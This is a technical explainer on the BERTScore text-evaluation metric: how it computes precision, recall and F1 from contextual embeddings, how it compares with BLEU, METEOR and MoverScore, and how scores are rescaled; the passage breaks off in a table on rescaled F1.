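# BERTScore: how it compares generated text with a reference, and how far its scores agree with human judgment

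## What problem was BERTScore built to solve?

BERTScore evaluates a machine-generated translation, caption or summary by comparing it with one that a person wrote for the same input. It returns numbers that should be higher the closer the two texts are in meaning. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues introduced the method in *BERTScore* (2019) and tested it on the output of 363 translation and captioning systems. It is named after BERT, a language model that Google researchers had released the year before.

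The machine's text is called the candidate, and the person's text is called the reference. In one pair from a German-to-English test set, the reference is "Kingfisher is closing 60 B&Q outlets across the country" and the candidate is "Kingfisher will close 60 B & Q stores nationwide". Any English reader can see that the candidate is a good translation, but it is hard to get a computer to give it a high score.

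Developers want to score generated text automatically because human evaluation is slow and expensive. Papineni and colleagues at IBM, who proposed the most widely used translation metric in *BLEU* (2002), complained that human evaluations can take weeks or months, while a developer changes a system every day and needs to know which changes helped. Raters also have to start again with each new version of the system, because it produces new sentences. For summaries, Lin estimated in *ROUGE* (2004) that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference, a yearly summarisation contest, would take more than 3,000 hours. People need to write references only once, and a program can then compare any number of candidates with them at almost no cost.

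### Counting shared words

The metrics that dominated the field before 2019, which this report calls surface metrics, compare the words or characters themselves. The best known, BLEU, counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each length from one word to four, it calculates the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and multiplies it by a penalty if the candidates are shorter than the references. An n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in a reference. Without this cap, the candidate "the the the the the the the" would score 7/7 on single words against "The cat is on the mat", instead of 2/7.

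ROUGE measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the candidate contains. This suits summaries, where the most common failing is leaving something out. One variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps.

METEOR (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) is less literal. It pairs the words of the two texts one to one, matching identical words first, then words with the same stem, then synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. It then computes 10PR / (R + 9P), where P is the share of the candidate's words that are matched and R is the share of the reference's words that are matched. This formula puts most of the weight on R. Finally, METEOR cuts the score by up to half if the matched words are scattered. The fraction it cuts is 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³, where a chunk is a run of matched words that are adjacent in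 both texts.

Zhang and colleagues show what goes wrong with a small example. The reference is "people like foreign cars". One candidate, "consumers prefer imported cars", means nearly the same thing. Another, "people like visiting places abroad", is about something else, yet BLEU and METEOR both score it higher. The arithmetic is easy to do by hand:

| Metric | "people like visiting places abroad" | "consumers prefer imported cars" |
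|---|---|---|
| BLEU, one- and two-word runs | 0.32 | 0 |
| ROUGE, single words | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| ROUGE-L, share of the reference | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| METEOR, identical words only | 0.46 | 0.13 |

The wrong candidate shares "people like" with the reference, while the right one shares only "cars". Standard BLEU, which compares runs of up to four words, gives both candidates zero because neither shares a three-word run with the reference. Banerjee and Lavie had already objected that BLEU's scores for single sentences can be meaningless for this reason. METEOR also matches synonyms, which would raise the right candidate's score to 0.47, just ahead of the wrong one's, but only if its dictionary links "imported" with "foreign".

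Surface metrics often fail to recognise a paraphrase, which is the first of two faults that Zhang and colleagues set out to fix. The fault also appears with real translations. Among 560 German-to-English pairs, human raters ranked the Kingfisher translation 38th for closeness to its reference, while BLEU ranked it 530th. Human translators' scores suffer too. Papineni and colleagues reported that a human translator's work scored 0.3468 on BLEU against four references and 0.2571 against two, out of a maximum of 1.

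The second fault is that n-gram metrics compare only short runs of words, so a change in order can reverse the meaning of a text and leave most of the matches intact. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "A because B" and "B because A". Suppose the reference is "grain prices rose sharply because the summer harvest failed" and the candidate is "the summer harvest failed because grain prices rose sharply". All nine words match, and so do six of the eight two-word runs, because the swap breaks only the two that include "because". BLEU computed on one- and two-word runs is 0.87. With longer clauses, the score gets closer to 1, because the swap still breaks only two runs.

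All the surface metrics have the first fault, but the second is much more serious in some than in others. Standard BLEU, which counts runs of up to four words, drops to 0.61 on the same pair, and ROUGE-L drops to 0.44. Lin designed ROUGE-L with this kind of error in mind. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", two-word ROUGE gives "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" the same score, while ROUGE-L gives them different scores. METEOR explicitly accounts for word order but still gives the swapped harvest sentence 0.98.

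### Vectors that depend on the sentence

To recognise that "imported" can replace "foreign", a program needs a measure of how similar two words are in meaning. Programs usually represent each word as an embedding, a vector (list) of several hundred numbers. The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It ranges from -1 to 1, and is 1 when the vectors point the same way.

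Word2vec, a method from 2013, made embeddings of this kind popular. It learns one vector per word by training a small network to predict which words occur nearby. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, and some relations between words can be expressed as vector arithmetic. For example, taking the vector for Berlin, subtracting Germany and adding France gives a vector close to the one for Paris.

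One vector per word is too few when a word has several senses. A crane is a bird in "the crane waded into the marsh" and a machine in "the crane lifted the steel beam", but word2vec has a single vector for both, some compromise between the two senses. A contextual embedding is a vector for a word *in a particular sentence*, so the two cranes get different vectors, and the first should be closer to "heron" than the second is.

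A program called an encoder computes these vectors. BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same family, are both encoders. An encoder first splits the text into tokens, which are words or, for rarer words, pieces of words. Each token starts with a fixed vector. The encoder then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 12 or 24 in the models that Zhang and colleagues mainly used. Each layer recomputes every token's vector as a weighted mixture of the vectors of all the tokens in the text, a step known as self-attention, and then transforms the result further. After a few layers, the vector for "crane" includes some information from "waded" and "marsh".

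BERT learns useful weights for those mixtures by predicting missing tokens. Its developers hide some of the tokens in a very large body of text, and for each gap the model uses the text on both sides to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the hidden token. In "the ___ waded into the marsh", the words "waded" and "marsh" help predict what is missing, so training favours weights that bring information from them into the vector at the gap. This requires only raw text, with no labels, which matters for a metric that is supposed to work in many languages. When Zhang and colleagues wrote, BERT covered 104 languages, while METEOR, which uses stemmers, synonym lists and paraphrase tables, had its full set of features in only five.

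Zhang and colleagues expected contextual embeddings to fix both faults, with paraphrases and with word order. The reasoning for paraphrases is fairly direct, since words that fit the same contexts get similar vectors. Word order can also affect the vectors, because self-attention has no window and a token at one end of a sentence can affect the vector of a token at the other end within a single layer. But a vector may contain information about word order without that information making much difference to a cosine, so whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

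### Earlier metrics that matched words by meaning

BERTScore matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, as measured by the cosine similarity between their contextual embeddings, and averages these similarities. Almost every part of this method already existed.

The pairing goes back at least to Corley and Mihalcea (2005), in *Measuring the Semantic Similarity of Texts*. For each noun or verb in one text, they found the most similar noun or verb in the other. Other words had to match exactly. They averaged the results, giving rare words more weight, then repeated the procedure in the opposite direction and averaged the two scores. Greedy matching means choosing the best match for each word separately, even if that match has already been used for another word.

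Corley and Mihalcea measured word similarity with WordNet rather than word vectors, mostly using the distance between two entries in its hierarchy of concepts. The results could be odd. They compared a sentence about jurors who "were taken into the courtroom" and asked to "fill out a questionnaire" with one about jurors who had to "complete a lengthy questionnaire". "Fill" and "complete" got a sensible 0.86, but "taken" and "asked" got a perfect 1.00. On a standard test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, their best combination of similarity measures without training was right 68.8% of the time, a small gain over the 66.1% from counting shared words. They also acknowledged that the method treats a sentence as a bag of words and ignores who did what to whom.

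*From Word Embeddings To Document Distances* (Kusner, Sun and colleagues, 2015) described the Word Mover's Distance, which uses word vectors instead of a dictionary. Kilian Weinberger co-wrote both that paper and the BERTScore paper. The method treats each document as a cloud of points, one for each word's word2vec vector, and measures how far the points of one cloud must move to become the other. "Obama speaks to the media in Illinois" has no content word in common with "The President greets the press in Chicago", but the distance between them is only 1.07, because "Obama" is near "President", "media" is near "press", and so on. The distance between the Chicago sentence and "The band gave a concert in Japan" is 1.63.

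The full Word Mover's Distance gives each word a share of its document's total weight. Unlike greedy matching, it requires every word in one document to send out all its weight and every word in the other to receive exactly its own share. Finding the plan that meets both conditions while moving the weight the shortest total distance is slow, because computing time grows faster than the cube of the number of distinct words. Kusner and colleagues therefore also tried dropping one condition, so that each word can send all its weight to its nearest neighbour. This relaxed version is a form of greedy matching that uses vectors. Its computing time grows only with the square of the number of distinct words, and its result is never larger than the full distance. They used it as a quick filter before the full calculation. They wanted to sort documents by topic, and did not test the distance as a score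 for translations.

The metric most similar to BERTScore is YiSi-1, a translation metric by Chi-kiu Lo of the National Research Council Canada. Its 2018 version matched words by the cosine similarity of their word2vec vectors, weighted them by rarity, and combined a score for the candidate's words with a score for the reference's words. It could also use a parser that labels who did what to whom. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the simple computation, without the parser, as an inspiration. Their main change was to use contextual vectors instead of fixed ones. *YiSi* (Lo, 2019) then replaced word2vec with BERT and followed Zhang and colleagues' recommendations on which of BERT's layers to use.

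Another way to get beyond word counts was to train a metric directly on human ratings. RUSE, one such metric, learned from ratings collected in 2015 and 2016 and was among the strongest competitors in 2018. Zhang and colleagues chose not to train BERTScore this way. Such training needs costly human judgments, and a metric trained on one kind of text may do badly on another. BERTScore uses an encoder that hasn't been trained on any evaluation task, although its designers did use human ratings to choose which layer to take the vectors from.

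### How researchers test a metric

A metric is useful only if its scores agree with human scores, and researchers measure that agreement by correlation. The main source of test data is the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which collects the output of many translation systems along with human ratings. In 2018 the raters saw a reference and a machine translation and judged how adequately the translation conveyed the reference's meaning. Zhang and colleagues based their main results on that year's data, which cover 149 systems and 14 language directions.

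They report two coefficients. Pearson's correlation measures how close the paired scores lie to a straight line. If x stands for the metric's scores, y for the human ones, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

and it runs from -1 to 1. Suppose people give three systems average ratings of 50, 60 and 70, and a metric gives them 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32. Then r is 1, even though the metric's scores are bunched together, because equal steps in one list go with equal steps in the other. If the metric gives the second system 0.32 and the third 0.31, r falls to 0.5.

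Kendall's correlation, written τ, depends only on the order of the scores, not on the size of the differences between them. It is the number of pairs of items that the metric and the people put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If people rate four translations of a sentence 90, 75, 60 and 40, and the metric gives them 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3, there are six pairs to compare. The metric puts five pairs in the same order as people do and reverses one, the middle two translations, so τ is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

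Either coefficient can measure agreement at the system level or the segment level. At the system level, each item is a whole translation system, with its scores averaged over a test set, as in the first example. This level matters to someone choosing which system to use. At the segment level, each item is a single sentence or passage, as in the second example, which is more useful for finding the bad translations in a batch. Zhang and colleagues use Pearson's coefficient for systems and Kendall's for segments, so the two sets of figures are not on the same scale.

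High agreement with human judgment is much easier to reach for whole systems than for single sentences, because errors on individual sentences cancel out. If a metric marks one of a system's sentences 20 points too low and another 20 points too high, the average is still right. BLEU's original test produced a correlation of 0.99 with ratings by English speakers, but it compared only five "systems". Two of them were human translators whose work scored at least twice as high as any machine's, and such a wide gap makes a high correlation easy to get. On seven Chinese-to-English systems from 2003, Banerjee and Lavie measured system-level correlations of 0.817 for BLEU and 0.964 for METEOR. On single sentences from the same data, METEOR's correlation fell to 0.331.

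Papineni and colleagues had expected this problem with BLEU. They noted that a system which writes "East Asian economy" is penalised heavily if every reference happens to have "economy of East Asia". They accepted this because, over a large test set with several translators, such mismatches should affect all systems alike. That reasoning doesn't apply when scoring one sentence against one reference, which is where recognising paraphrases can improve a metric most.

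## How is a BERTScore computed?

BERTScore takes one candidate and one reference and returns a precision, a recall and an F1. An encoder first turns both texts into vectors, which is the only complicated step. The rest is arithmetic simple enough to do by hand for a short sentence.

### From text to vectors

BERTScore first splits each text into tokens, using the encoder's tokenizer. Each piece of a split word counts as a separate token, so a surname that breaks into four pieces has four times the influence of a common word on an unweighted average. RoBERTa's tokenizer produces extra tokens when a text has several spaces in a row, so Zhang and colleagues, in their software's documentation, recommend removing the extra spaces first.

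The encoder then processes the two texts separately, so the vector for "cat" in the candidate depends on the other words in the candidate but not on the reference. When both texts contain the same word, the cosine similarity between its two vectors is usually below 1 because the surrounding words differ.

BERT and RoBERTa can handle at most 512 tokens, including two markers that the encoder adds at the start and end of the text. The software cuts off everything after the first 510 tokens of text, so if the candidate is a five-page report, a mistake on the last page can't affect its score.

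BERTScore uses the vectors from a single layer of the encoder, which for the default English encoder is the 17th of 24. The software divides each vector by its length, giving it a length of 1. The cosine between two such vectors is their inner product, which is the sum of the products of entries in matching positions. For example, (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (4, 3) becomes (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.

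### The table of similarities

The next step is to compute the cosine between every token of the reference and every token of the candidate. Suppose the reference is "the cat slept" and the candidate is "a cat dozed quietly". With three tokens in one and four in the other, there are twelve cosines. The numbers in this table are invented, to keep the arithmetic simple:

| Reference token | a | cat | dozed | quietly | Best in row |
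|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| cat | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| slept | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| **Best in column** | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.50 | |

Recall is the average of the row maxima. It measures how well the candidate covers the reference:

(0.80 + 0.95 + 0.85) / 3 = 0.867

Precision is the average of the column maxima. It measures how much of the candidate has support in the reference:

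(0.80 + 0.95 + 0.85 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.775

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

2 × 0.775 × 0.867 / (0.775 + 0.867) = 0.818

In general, let the reference have k tokens and the candidate l tokens, and let sᵢⱼ be the cosine between the i-th reference token and the j-th candidate token. Then

R = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

P = (1/l) Σⱼ maxᵢ sᵢⱼ

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision is lower than recall in the example because the reference has no word for how the cat slept, which leaves "quietly" without a good match. The best match for "quietly" is "slept", at 0.50, and precision includes that score. Without the "quietly" column, precision would be 0.867, the same as recall. The 0.50 doesn't affect recall because "slept" has a better match in "dozed". In a real calculation, adding "quietly" would also slightly change the vectors of the candidate's other tokens, so recall might change slightly.

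Leaving something out lowers recall rather than precision. If "a cat dozed quietly" were the reference and "the cat slept" the candidate, the rows and columns would swap, giving a recall of 0.775 and a precision of 0.867. F1 would still be 0.818, so a user can't tell from F1 alone whether a candidate added something or left something out.

The same formulas describe plain word matching if each cosine is replaced with 1 for identical words and 0 for different ones. In this example, only "cat" would match, so recall would be 1/3, precision 1/4 and F1 0.286. BERTScore is single-word matching with partial credit determined by the encoder.

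BERTScore's averages leave out the markers at the start and end of each text. For example, in mbrs, a library that uses metrics to choose among candidate outputs, the code for unweighted scoring gives every ordinary token a weight of 1 and the end marker a weight of 0. But programs differ in whether an ordinary token can match a marker in the other text. The original code allows this, according to the documentation of SpeechBrain, a speech-processing toolkit with its own version of BERTScore. A word with no good counterpart could then get its best score from a marker. SpeechBrain's version forbids such matches by default, so the two programs can give slightly different scores to the same pair of sentences.

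Users can also turn on baseline rescaling, which spreads the scores over a wider range without changing their order.

### Giving rare tokens more weight

A plain average treats "the" and "slept" as equally important, although a candidate that gets "slept" wrong has a much bigger problem. The optional remedy is idf weighting, short for inverse document frequency. If M is the number of references in the test set and m is the number that contain the token w, then

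idf(w) = −log(m / M)

With natural logarithms and 1,000 references, a token found in 905 of them has a weight of about 0.1, one found in 135 has a weight of about 2, and one found in 50 has a weight of about 3. A token found in every reference has a weight of 0. A token that appears in a candidate but in none of the references would have an infinite weight, so Zhang and colleagues add one to the counts. They take the counts only from the references, so every system tested on the same data gets the same weights.

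Recall becomes a weighted average:

R = Σᵢ idf(xᵢ) maxⱼ sᵢⱼ / Σᵢ idf(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the i-th token of the reference. If "the", "cat" and "slept" have weights of 0.1, 2 and 3, recall in the example is

(0.1 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.95 + 3 × 0.85) / 5.1 = 0.888

Recall rises from 0.867 because "the", which had the weakest match of the three, now has little weight. Precision is weighted too, using the weights of the candidate's tokens. Suppose these are 0.1 for "a", 2 for "cat", 5 for "dozed" and 4 for "quietly". Precision then falls from 0.775 to 0.741 because the badly matched word is rare, and F1 falls from 0.818 to 0.808. Idf weighting can therefore raise or lower a score, depending on whether the rare words have good matches.

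Zhang and colleagues warn that idf weights from a very small set of references can be inaccurate. In a set of ten, most content words occur in one reference or none, so the counts are a poor measure of how common a word is. With enough text, the exact choice of text seems to matter less. Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022), in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*, replaced the original weights with weights from randomly assembled collections of 2,000 English segments, and BERTScore agreed with human ratings of English translations almost as well as before.

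Zhang and colleagues found that idf weighting sometimes helped a little in translation and sometimes didn't, so they ran most of their remaining experiments without it. The weights made a clearer difference for image captions. In the software, idf weighting is off by default.

### What greedy matching allows

Greedy matching lets several tokens match the same token in the other text, which is useful when one text uses more words than the other to say the same thing. If the reference has "died" and the candidate has "passed away", both "passed" and "away" can match "died". One-to-one matching would leave "away" unmatched or pair it with an unrelated word.

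The drawback is that a candidate can repeat a word without being penalised. Suppose the candidate were "a cat dozed dozed", and both copies of "dozed" had the same cosines as the single one in the table. Both would match "slept" at 0.85, and precision and F1 would both be 0.86. That is higher than the F1 of 0.82 for "a cat dozed quietly", which is a much better sentence. A real encoder would give the two copies different vectors, and the oddity of the sentence might lower some of the cosines, but the matching itself does not penalise the second "dozed". BERTScore has no cap on repeated matches like BLEU's, and relies on recall to lower the scores of the worst cases. Seven copies of "the" would have high precision against "The cat is on the mat", but low recall, because "cat" and "mat" would have no close match.

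Unlike METEOR and ROUGE-L, BERTScore also has no term for word order. Shuffling the columns of the table doesn't change the row and column maxima, so all three scores stay the same. Any sensitivity to word order has to come from the vectors. If the vectors didn't depend on context, "grain prices rose sharply because the summer harvest failed" would get a perfect score against its reversed version, since every word would match an exact copy of itself.

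An alternative is to choose all the pairs together, so that each word is used at most once and the total similarity is as high as possible. Rus and Lintean (2012), in *A Comparison of Greedy and Optimal Assessment of Natural Language Student Input*, proposed an optimal method of this general kind for assessing what students type into automated tutoring systems. In the example above, the best one-to-one pairing would match "the" with "a", "cat" with "cat" and "slept" with "dozed". Greedy matching finds these pairs too, but one-to-one pairing would leave "quietly" without a partner.

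### MoverScore and optimal transport

A few months after BERTScore appeared, Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019), in *MoverScore*, combined contextual embeddings with the Word Mover's Distance. MoverScore gives each text a total weight of 1, divided among its tokens, and looks for the cheapest way to move the weight of one text onto the other. If cᵢⱼ is the distance between two tokens' vectors and fᵢⱼ is the amount of weight that moves between them, the task is to minimise

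Σᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ

subject to the two requirements of the Word Mover's Distance: tokens in the first text send out exactly their own weight, and tokens in the second receive exactly theirs. The solution is called an optimal transport plan.

The cat example shows what the second requirement does. Give each of the three reference tokens a weight of 1/3 and each of the four candidate tokens a weight of 1/4. The token "the" can send only 1/4 to "a", which leaves it with 1/12. The same happens with "cat" and "slept" after they have filled "cat" and "dozed". The three leftover twelfths all have to go to "quietly", at similarities of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.50. The average similarity over the whole plan is

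(0.80 + 0.95 + 0.85) / 4 + (0.20 + 0.25 + 0.50) / 12 = 0.729

(MoverScore uses straight-line distances instead of cosines. For vectors of length 1, the distance is √(2 − 2 × cosine), and the best plan in this example is the same.)

The result is lower than both BERTScore's recall and its precision, and with the same vectors and weights it can never be higher than either. Dropping one of the two requirements leaves greedy matching, as in the relaxed distance of Kusner and colleagues. Recall drops the requirement on the candidate's side, and precision drops the one on the reference's side.

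Zhao and colleagues thought the full problem was worth solving. They argued that a metric should reflect both how much a candidate shares with the reference and how far it departs from it, and that a distance between whole texts does both. They also preferred "soft" alignment, which can spread one token's weight over several related tokens, to BERTScore's "hard" alignment. They describe hard alignment as one-to-one, which is true only in the sense that each token has a single best match, since many tokens can share the same match.

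On translations into English from seven languages in the 2017 WMT data (WMT17), MoverScore's average segment-level Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.743, against 0.719 for BERTScore. MoverScore was also slightly ahead on summaries and captions. But it differs from BERTScore in more than how it matches words. Its encoder had extra training on MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and MoverScore combined the vectors of the last five layers instead of using one. Without the extra training, its average on the translations was 0.725, so most of its lead there came from that training rather than from transport.

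Zhao and colleagues also compared BERTScore's greedy matching with single-word transport on four of the seven languages, using vectors from the same layer of the same encoder. The average correlations were 0.69 for BERTScore's recall, 0.70 for its precision, and 0.72 for both its F1 and single-word transport. Greedy matching therefore matched transport's average when precision and recall were combined. Zhao and colleagues suggest that contextual embeddings already soften hard matches, because each token's vector contains information about the whole sentence.

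Zhang and colleagues answered with an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one component at a time. They took MoverScore's improvements one by one and applied them both to transport and to BERTScore, on the same WMT17 data. In the plain setting, the correlation for German to English was 0.680 for BERTScore and 0.655 for single-word transport, and BERTScore was ahead of single-word transport in all seven languages. Averaged over the seven, their results work out as follows:

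| Setting | Transport, single words | Transport, two-word runs | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.698 | 0.705 | 0.717 |
| Idf weights | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.717 |
| Idf weights, MultiNLI training | 0.726 | 0.726 | 0.732 |
| Idf weights, MultiNLI training, five layers | 0.735 | 0.735 | 0.741 |
| All of these, without punctuation or later word pieces | 0.737 | 0.736 | 0.739 |

The authors concluded that transport brings no consistent improvement on average, though results vary by language. With all the changes in place, BERTScore leads on German by 0.717 to 0.708, while single-word transport leads on Turkish by 0.762 to 0.757 and on Chinese by 0.744 to 0.738. These gaps are small, and the encoder matters more than the matching method. Extra training on MultiNLI adds about 0.014 to either method.

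Idf weights also raise the average for single-word transport by 0.014 but leave BERTScore's unchanged, probably because transport must match the full weight of every token. Without idf, a surplus "the" or comma carries as much weight as a noun, and transport has to send that weight to a token that may be quite unrelated. Greedy matching can instead pair the surplus token with a similar token that already has a match.

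Both of these comparisons came from people with a metric of their own to defend, so the rerun by Chen and colleagues is useful. One of its three authors, Steffen Eger, had also co-written *MoverScore*. With the same BERT model in both metrics, and each metric's own settings otherwise, the WMT17 averages were identical at 0.718. BERTScore was slightly ahead on the data from the other three years:

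| Test data | Coefficient | MoverScore | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT15 | Pearson | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| WMT16 | Pearson | 0.685 | 0.689 |
| WMT17 | Pearson | 0.718 | 0.718 |
| WMT18 | Kendall | 0.350 | 0.354 |

Chen and colleagues doubt that more complicated alignment has any critical effect. They found that in languages with many word endings, such as Turkish and Russian, how the text is prepared can matter more than the choice between greedy matching and transport. Preparation includes deciding whether to keep all the pieces of a split word or only the first.

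Most of this evidence is about single translated sentences, where candidate and reference have roughly the same length and content. Optimal transport may be more useful for other kinds of text. *Measuring What is Repeated and Novel in Earnings Disclosures Using Optimal Transport* (2026) uses it to align paragraphs in companies' press releases with paragraphs in their conference calls, on the grounds that greedy matching can miss cases where several paragraphs in one document correspond to a single point in the other. This is a fair objection to matching in one direction, since a search from the single point finds only the best-matching paragraph. It applies less to BERTScore, which also searches in the other direction and can match each of those paragraphs to the same point.

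Standard transport also has a problem when a word has no counterpart, as with "quietly", which had to take some weight even from "the". *Grammatical Error Correction Evaluation by Optimally Transporting Edit Representation* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) instead uses unbalanced transport, which replaces the two strict requirements with penalties so that some of the weight can stay where it is. Its metric is for systems that correct grammar, where candidate and reference share most of their words. In a 20-token sentence, 19 perfect matches and one at 0.40 average 0.97, so the one word that matters has little effect on a metric that averages over all tokens. Goto and colleagues avoid this by comparing only the edits that turn the original sentence into each text.

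### Several references and whole test sets

Some test sets have more than one reference for each input. The captioning data that Zhang and colleagues used, for example, have about five captions per image. BERTScore compares the candidate with each reference separately and keeps the highest score. If "a cat dozed quietly" gets 0.82 against one reference and 0.74 against another, its score is 0.82. *References Matter* (2025) also uses the highest score.

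Taking the maximum score across references makes sense if each reference is one acceptable answer among many, because a candidate shouldn't score lower for differing from the others. But adding a reference can raise a score and never lower it, so an average score computed with five references per input isn't comparable with one computed with a single reference.

The rule also means that a candidate gets no credit for combining details from different references. Suppose one reference mentions a dog and a beach, another mentions a dog and a red ball, and the candidate mentions all three. Each reference lacks something in the candidate, so both scores are imperfect, and BERTScore keeps the higher one. BLEU would match "beach" to one reference and "red ball" to the other.

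To score a whole system, Zhang and colleagues average the scores of its sentences, so a five-word sentence counts as much as a fifty-word one. SpeechBrain does the same by default, but it can also average over all tokens in the test set, which gives long sentences more influence. BLEU, by contrast, adds up the matches over the whole test set before dividing.

### Running cost

BERTScore is slower to compute than BLEU but still fast. On a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2017, Zhang and colleagues scored the 2,998 sentences of the 2018 English-to-German test set in 15.6 seconds, or about 192 per second. SacreBLEU, a standard BLEU program, took 5.4 seconds. They considered BERTScore fast enough to run repeatedly while training a translation model, for example to decide when to stop. It is much slower on an ordinary processor, and they write in their documentation that a graphics card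 is usually necessary.

BERTScore's matching needs one cosine for each pair of tokens, so two 20-token sentences need 400 and two 500-token passages need 250,000. Graphics cards do this kind of calculation well. Full transport needs the same cosines and must also solve a much slower optimisation problem. Researchers have looked for shortcuts, and *Improving Text Generation Evaluation with Batch Centering and Tempered Word Mover Distance* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2020) proposes a faster "tempered" version of the Word Mover's Distance. For scoring translated sentences, BERTScore's matching takes less computation than full transport and agrees with human raters about equally well.

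## What does a given score mean, and how much do the settings change it?

A single BERTScore is hard to interpret. Scores can range from -1 to 1, but those from the large RoBERTa model often lie between 0.85 and 0.95, according to *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note by three of the metric's designers. Two unrelated sentences can get an F1 of almost 0.86, so someone who reads 0.86 like an exam mark of 86% may overestimate how good it is.

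*What Comes Next?* (2026) evaluates models that continue a story. Across 32 configurations, BERTScore ranged only from 8.02 to 9.08 on a scale of 0 to 10, while the average rating from three language-model judges ranged from 3.30 to 9.39. The two still ranked the configurations in a fairly similar order, with a correlation of 0.70 between the rankings. Scores in a narrow range can therefore still be useful, but it is hard to tell how large a difference has to be before it matters.

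### Why unrelated words get similar vectors

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that the average cosine between two random words is well above 0 in nearly every layer of the language models BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. The average would be about 0 if the words' vectors pointed evenly in all directions, but they lie in a narrow cone, a property that researchers call anisotropy. In GPT-2's last layer, two random words have a cosine of almost 1.

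Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured the average cosine for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The table gives their results for two older methods with one fixed vector per word, and for two encoders at the layers that BERTScore uses:

| Model | Average cosine of random tokens | Share from the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe (fixed vectors) | 0.10 | 11% |
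| word2vec (fixed vectors) | 0.13 | 3% |
| BERT-base, layer 9 | 0.38 | 74% |
| RoBERTa-base, layer 10 | 0.69 | 70% |

The last column shows what causes most of the effect. A vector in either encoder has 768 entries, or dimensions, and a cosine is a sum with one term for each. Timkey and van Schijndel found that one to five "rogue" dimensions contribute most of that sum, because their values are far from zero for nearly every token. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, -1) have opposite second entries, but their cosine is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8 because they share a large first entry.

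A rogue dimension adds a different amount to the cosine of each pair of tokens, so it can distort the differences between scores instead of just raising them all equally. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the largest dimension, the new cosines explained only 22% of the variance in the old ones for BERT-base at layer 9, and 57% for RoBERTa-base at layer 10. They also found that the rogue dimensions correlate strongly with a token's position and with punctuation, and that they are not the ones with the most influence on the model's predictions. Some of the difference between two BERTScores may therefore have little to do with meaning, but it is unclear how much, because they studied random pairs of tokens, whereas BERTScore uses only the best match for each token.

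Standardising each dimension, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, made cosines agree better with human ratings of how similar two words are. BERTScore doesn't standardise its embeddings this way.

Researchers still disagree about what causes anisotropy. Some blamed the usual training objective, predicting tokens from a vocabulary in which most tokens are rare. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, also found it in language models with objectives that should avoid this problem, and in models trained on data other than text. They think it comes from the architecture. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) suggests that syntax and word frequency may explain part of it, and cites recent work that doesn't treat it as purely a defect. If Godey and colleagues are right, switching to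 a newer encoder of similar design won't get rid of the narrow band of scores.

Greedy matching raises scores further. Two unrelated English sentences usually share a few tokens, such as "the" and a full stop, and even a word with no real counterpart is given its highest cosine similarity with any token in the other sentence.

### Baseline rescaling

Baseline rescaling, which is optional, turns a score s into

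(s − b) / (1 − b)

where b is the average score of unrelated sentence pairs. To estimate b, Zhang and colleagues paired random sentences from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web text, and averaged the BERTScores of a million such pairs. (The designers' note describes a million sentences in half a million pairs, but either number is more than enough for a stable average.) BLEU on these pairs is around zero. Each combination of language, encoder and layer needs its own b, and so do precision, recall and F1.

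For English with RoBERTa-large, the baseline b is about 0.83. Rescaling turns a raw score of 0.83 into 0, 0.90 into 0.41, and 0.95 into 0.71, and leaves 1 unchanged. A gap of 0.01 between two systems becomes about 0.06. On the German-to-English translations from WMT18, rescaling lowers the average score from 0.9311 to 0.5758.

Rescaling is a change of units, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. It doesn't change rankings by precision, recall or F1, or the Pearson and Kendall correlations with human ratings. It makes the scores easier to read but doesn't make the metric more accurate. In particular, the rogue dimensions still affect the cosines.

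Rescaling helps most when scores come from different encoders. Zhang and colleagues used multilingual BERT to score one system's English-to-German translations at 0.867, and RoBERTa-large to score another system's German-to-English translations at 0.943. After rescaling, the scores are 0.656 and 0.664. These figures imply that the baseline, b, is about 0.61 for the German setup and 0.83 for the English one. An English text that RoBERTa-large scored at 0.867 would rescale to only about 0.2.

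One trap is to calculate F1 from rescaled precision and recall. Suppose b is 0.83 for all three scores, candidate A has precision and recall of 0.90, and candidate B has precision of 0.95 and recall of 0.86:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw F1 | 0.900 | 0.903 |
| Raw F1, then rescaled | 0.41 | 0.43 |
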